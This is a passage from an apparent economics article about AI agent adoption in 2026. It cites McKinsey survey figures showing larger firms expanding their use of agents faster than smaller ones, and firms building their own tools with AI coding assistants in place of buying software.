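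Large companies have been quicker to adopt AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were expanding their use of agents beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has no obvious reason to understate progress. Most American firms are small, and if they haven't begun to use agents widely, better agents can't yet have done much for them.

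The official figures run to September 2026, so they cover part of the period in which agents improved. They show no acceleration over the previous year, but they would easily miss an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point, or a large one confined to a few hundred companies.

The effect on software suppliers may come sooner. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said that their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. That supports the fear that drove down software shares in February. The February survey could also have missed this benefit to the companies building their own tools. A company that replaces licensed software with its own tool may save money, but if its sales and headcount stay the same, an executive would correctly answer that AI had had no impact on sales per employee.
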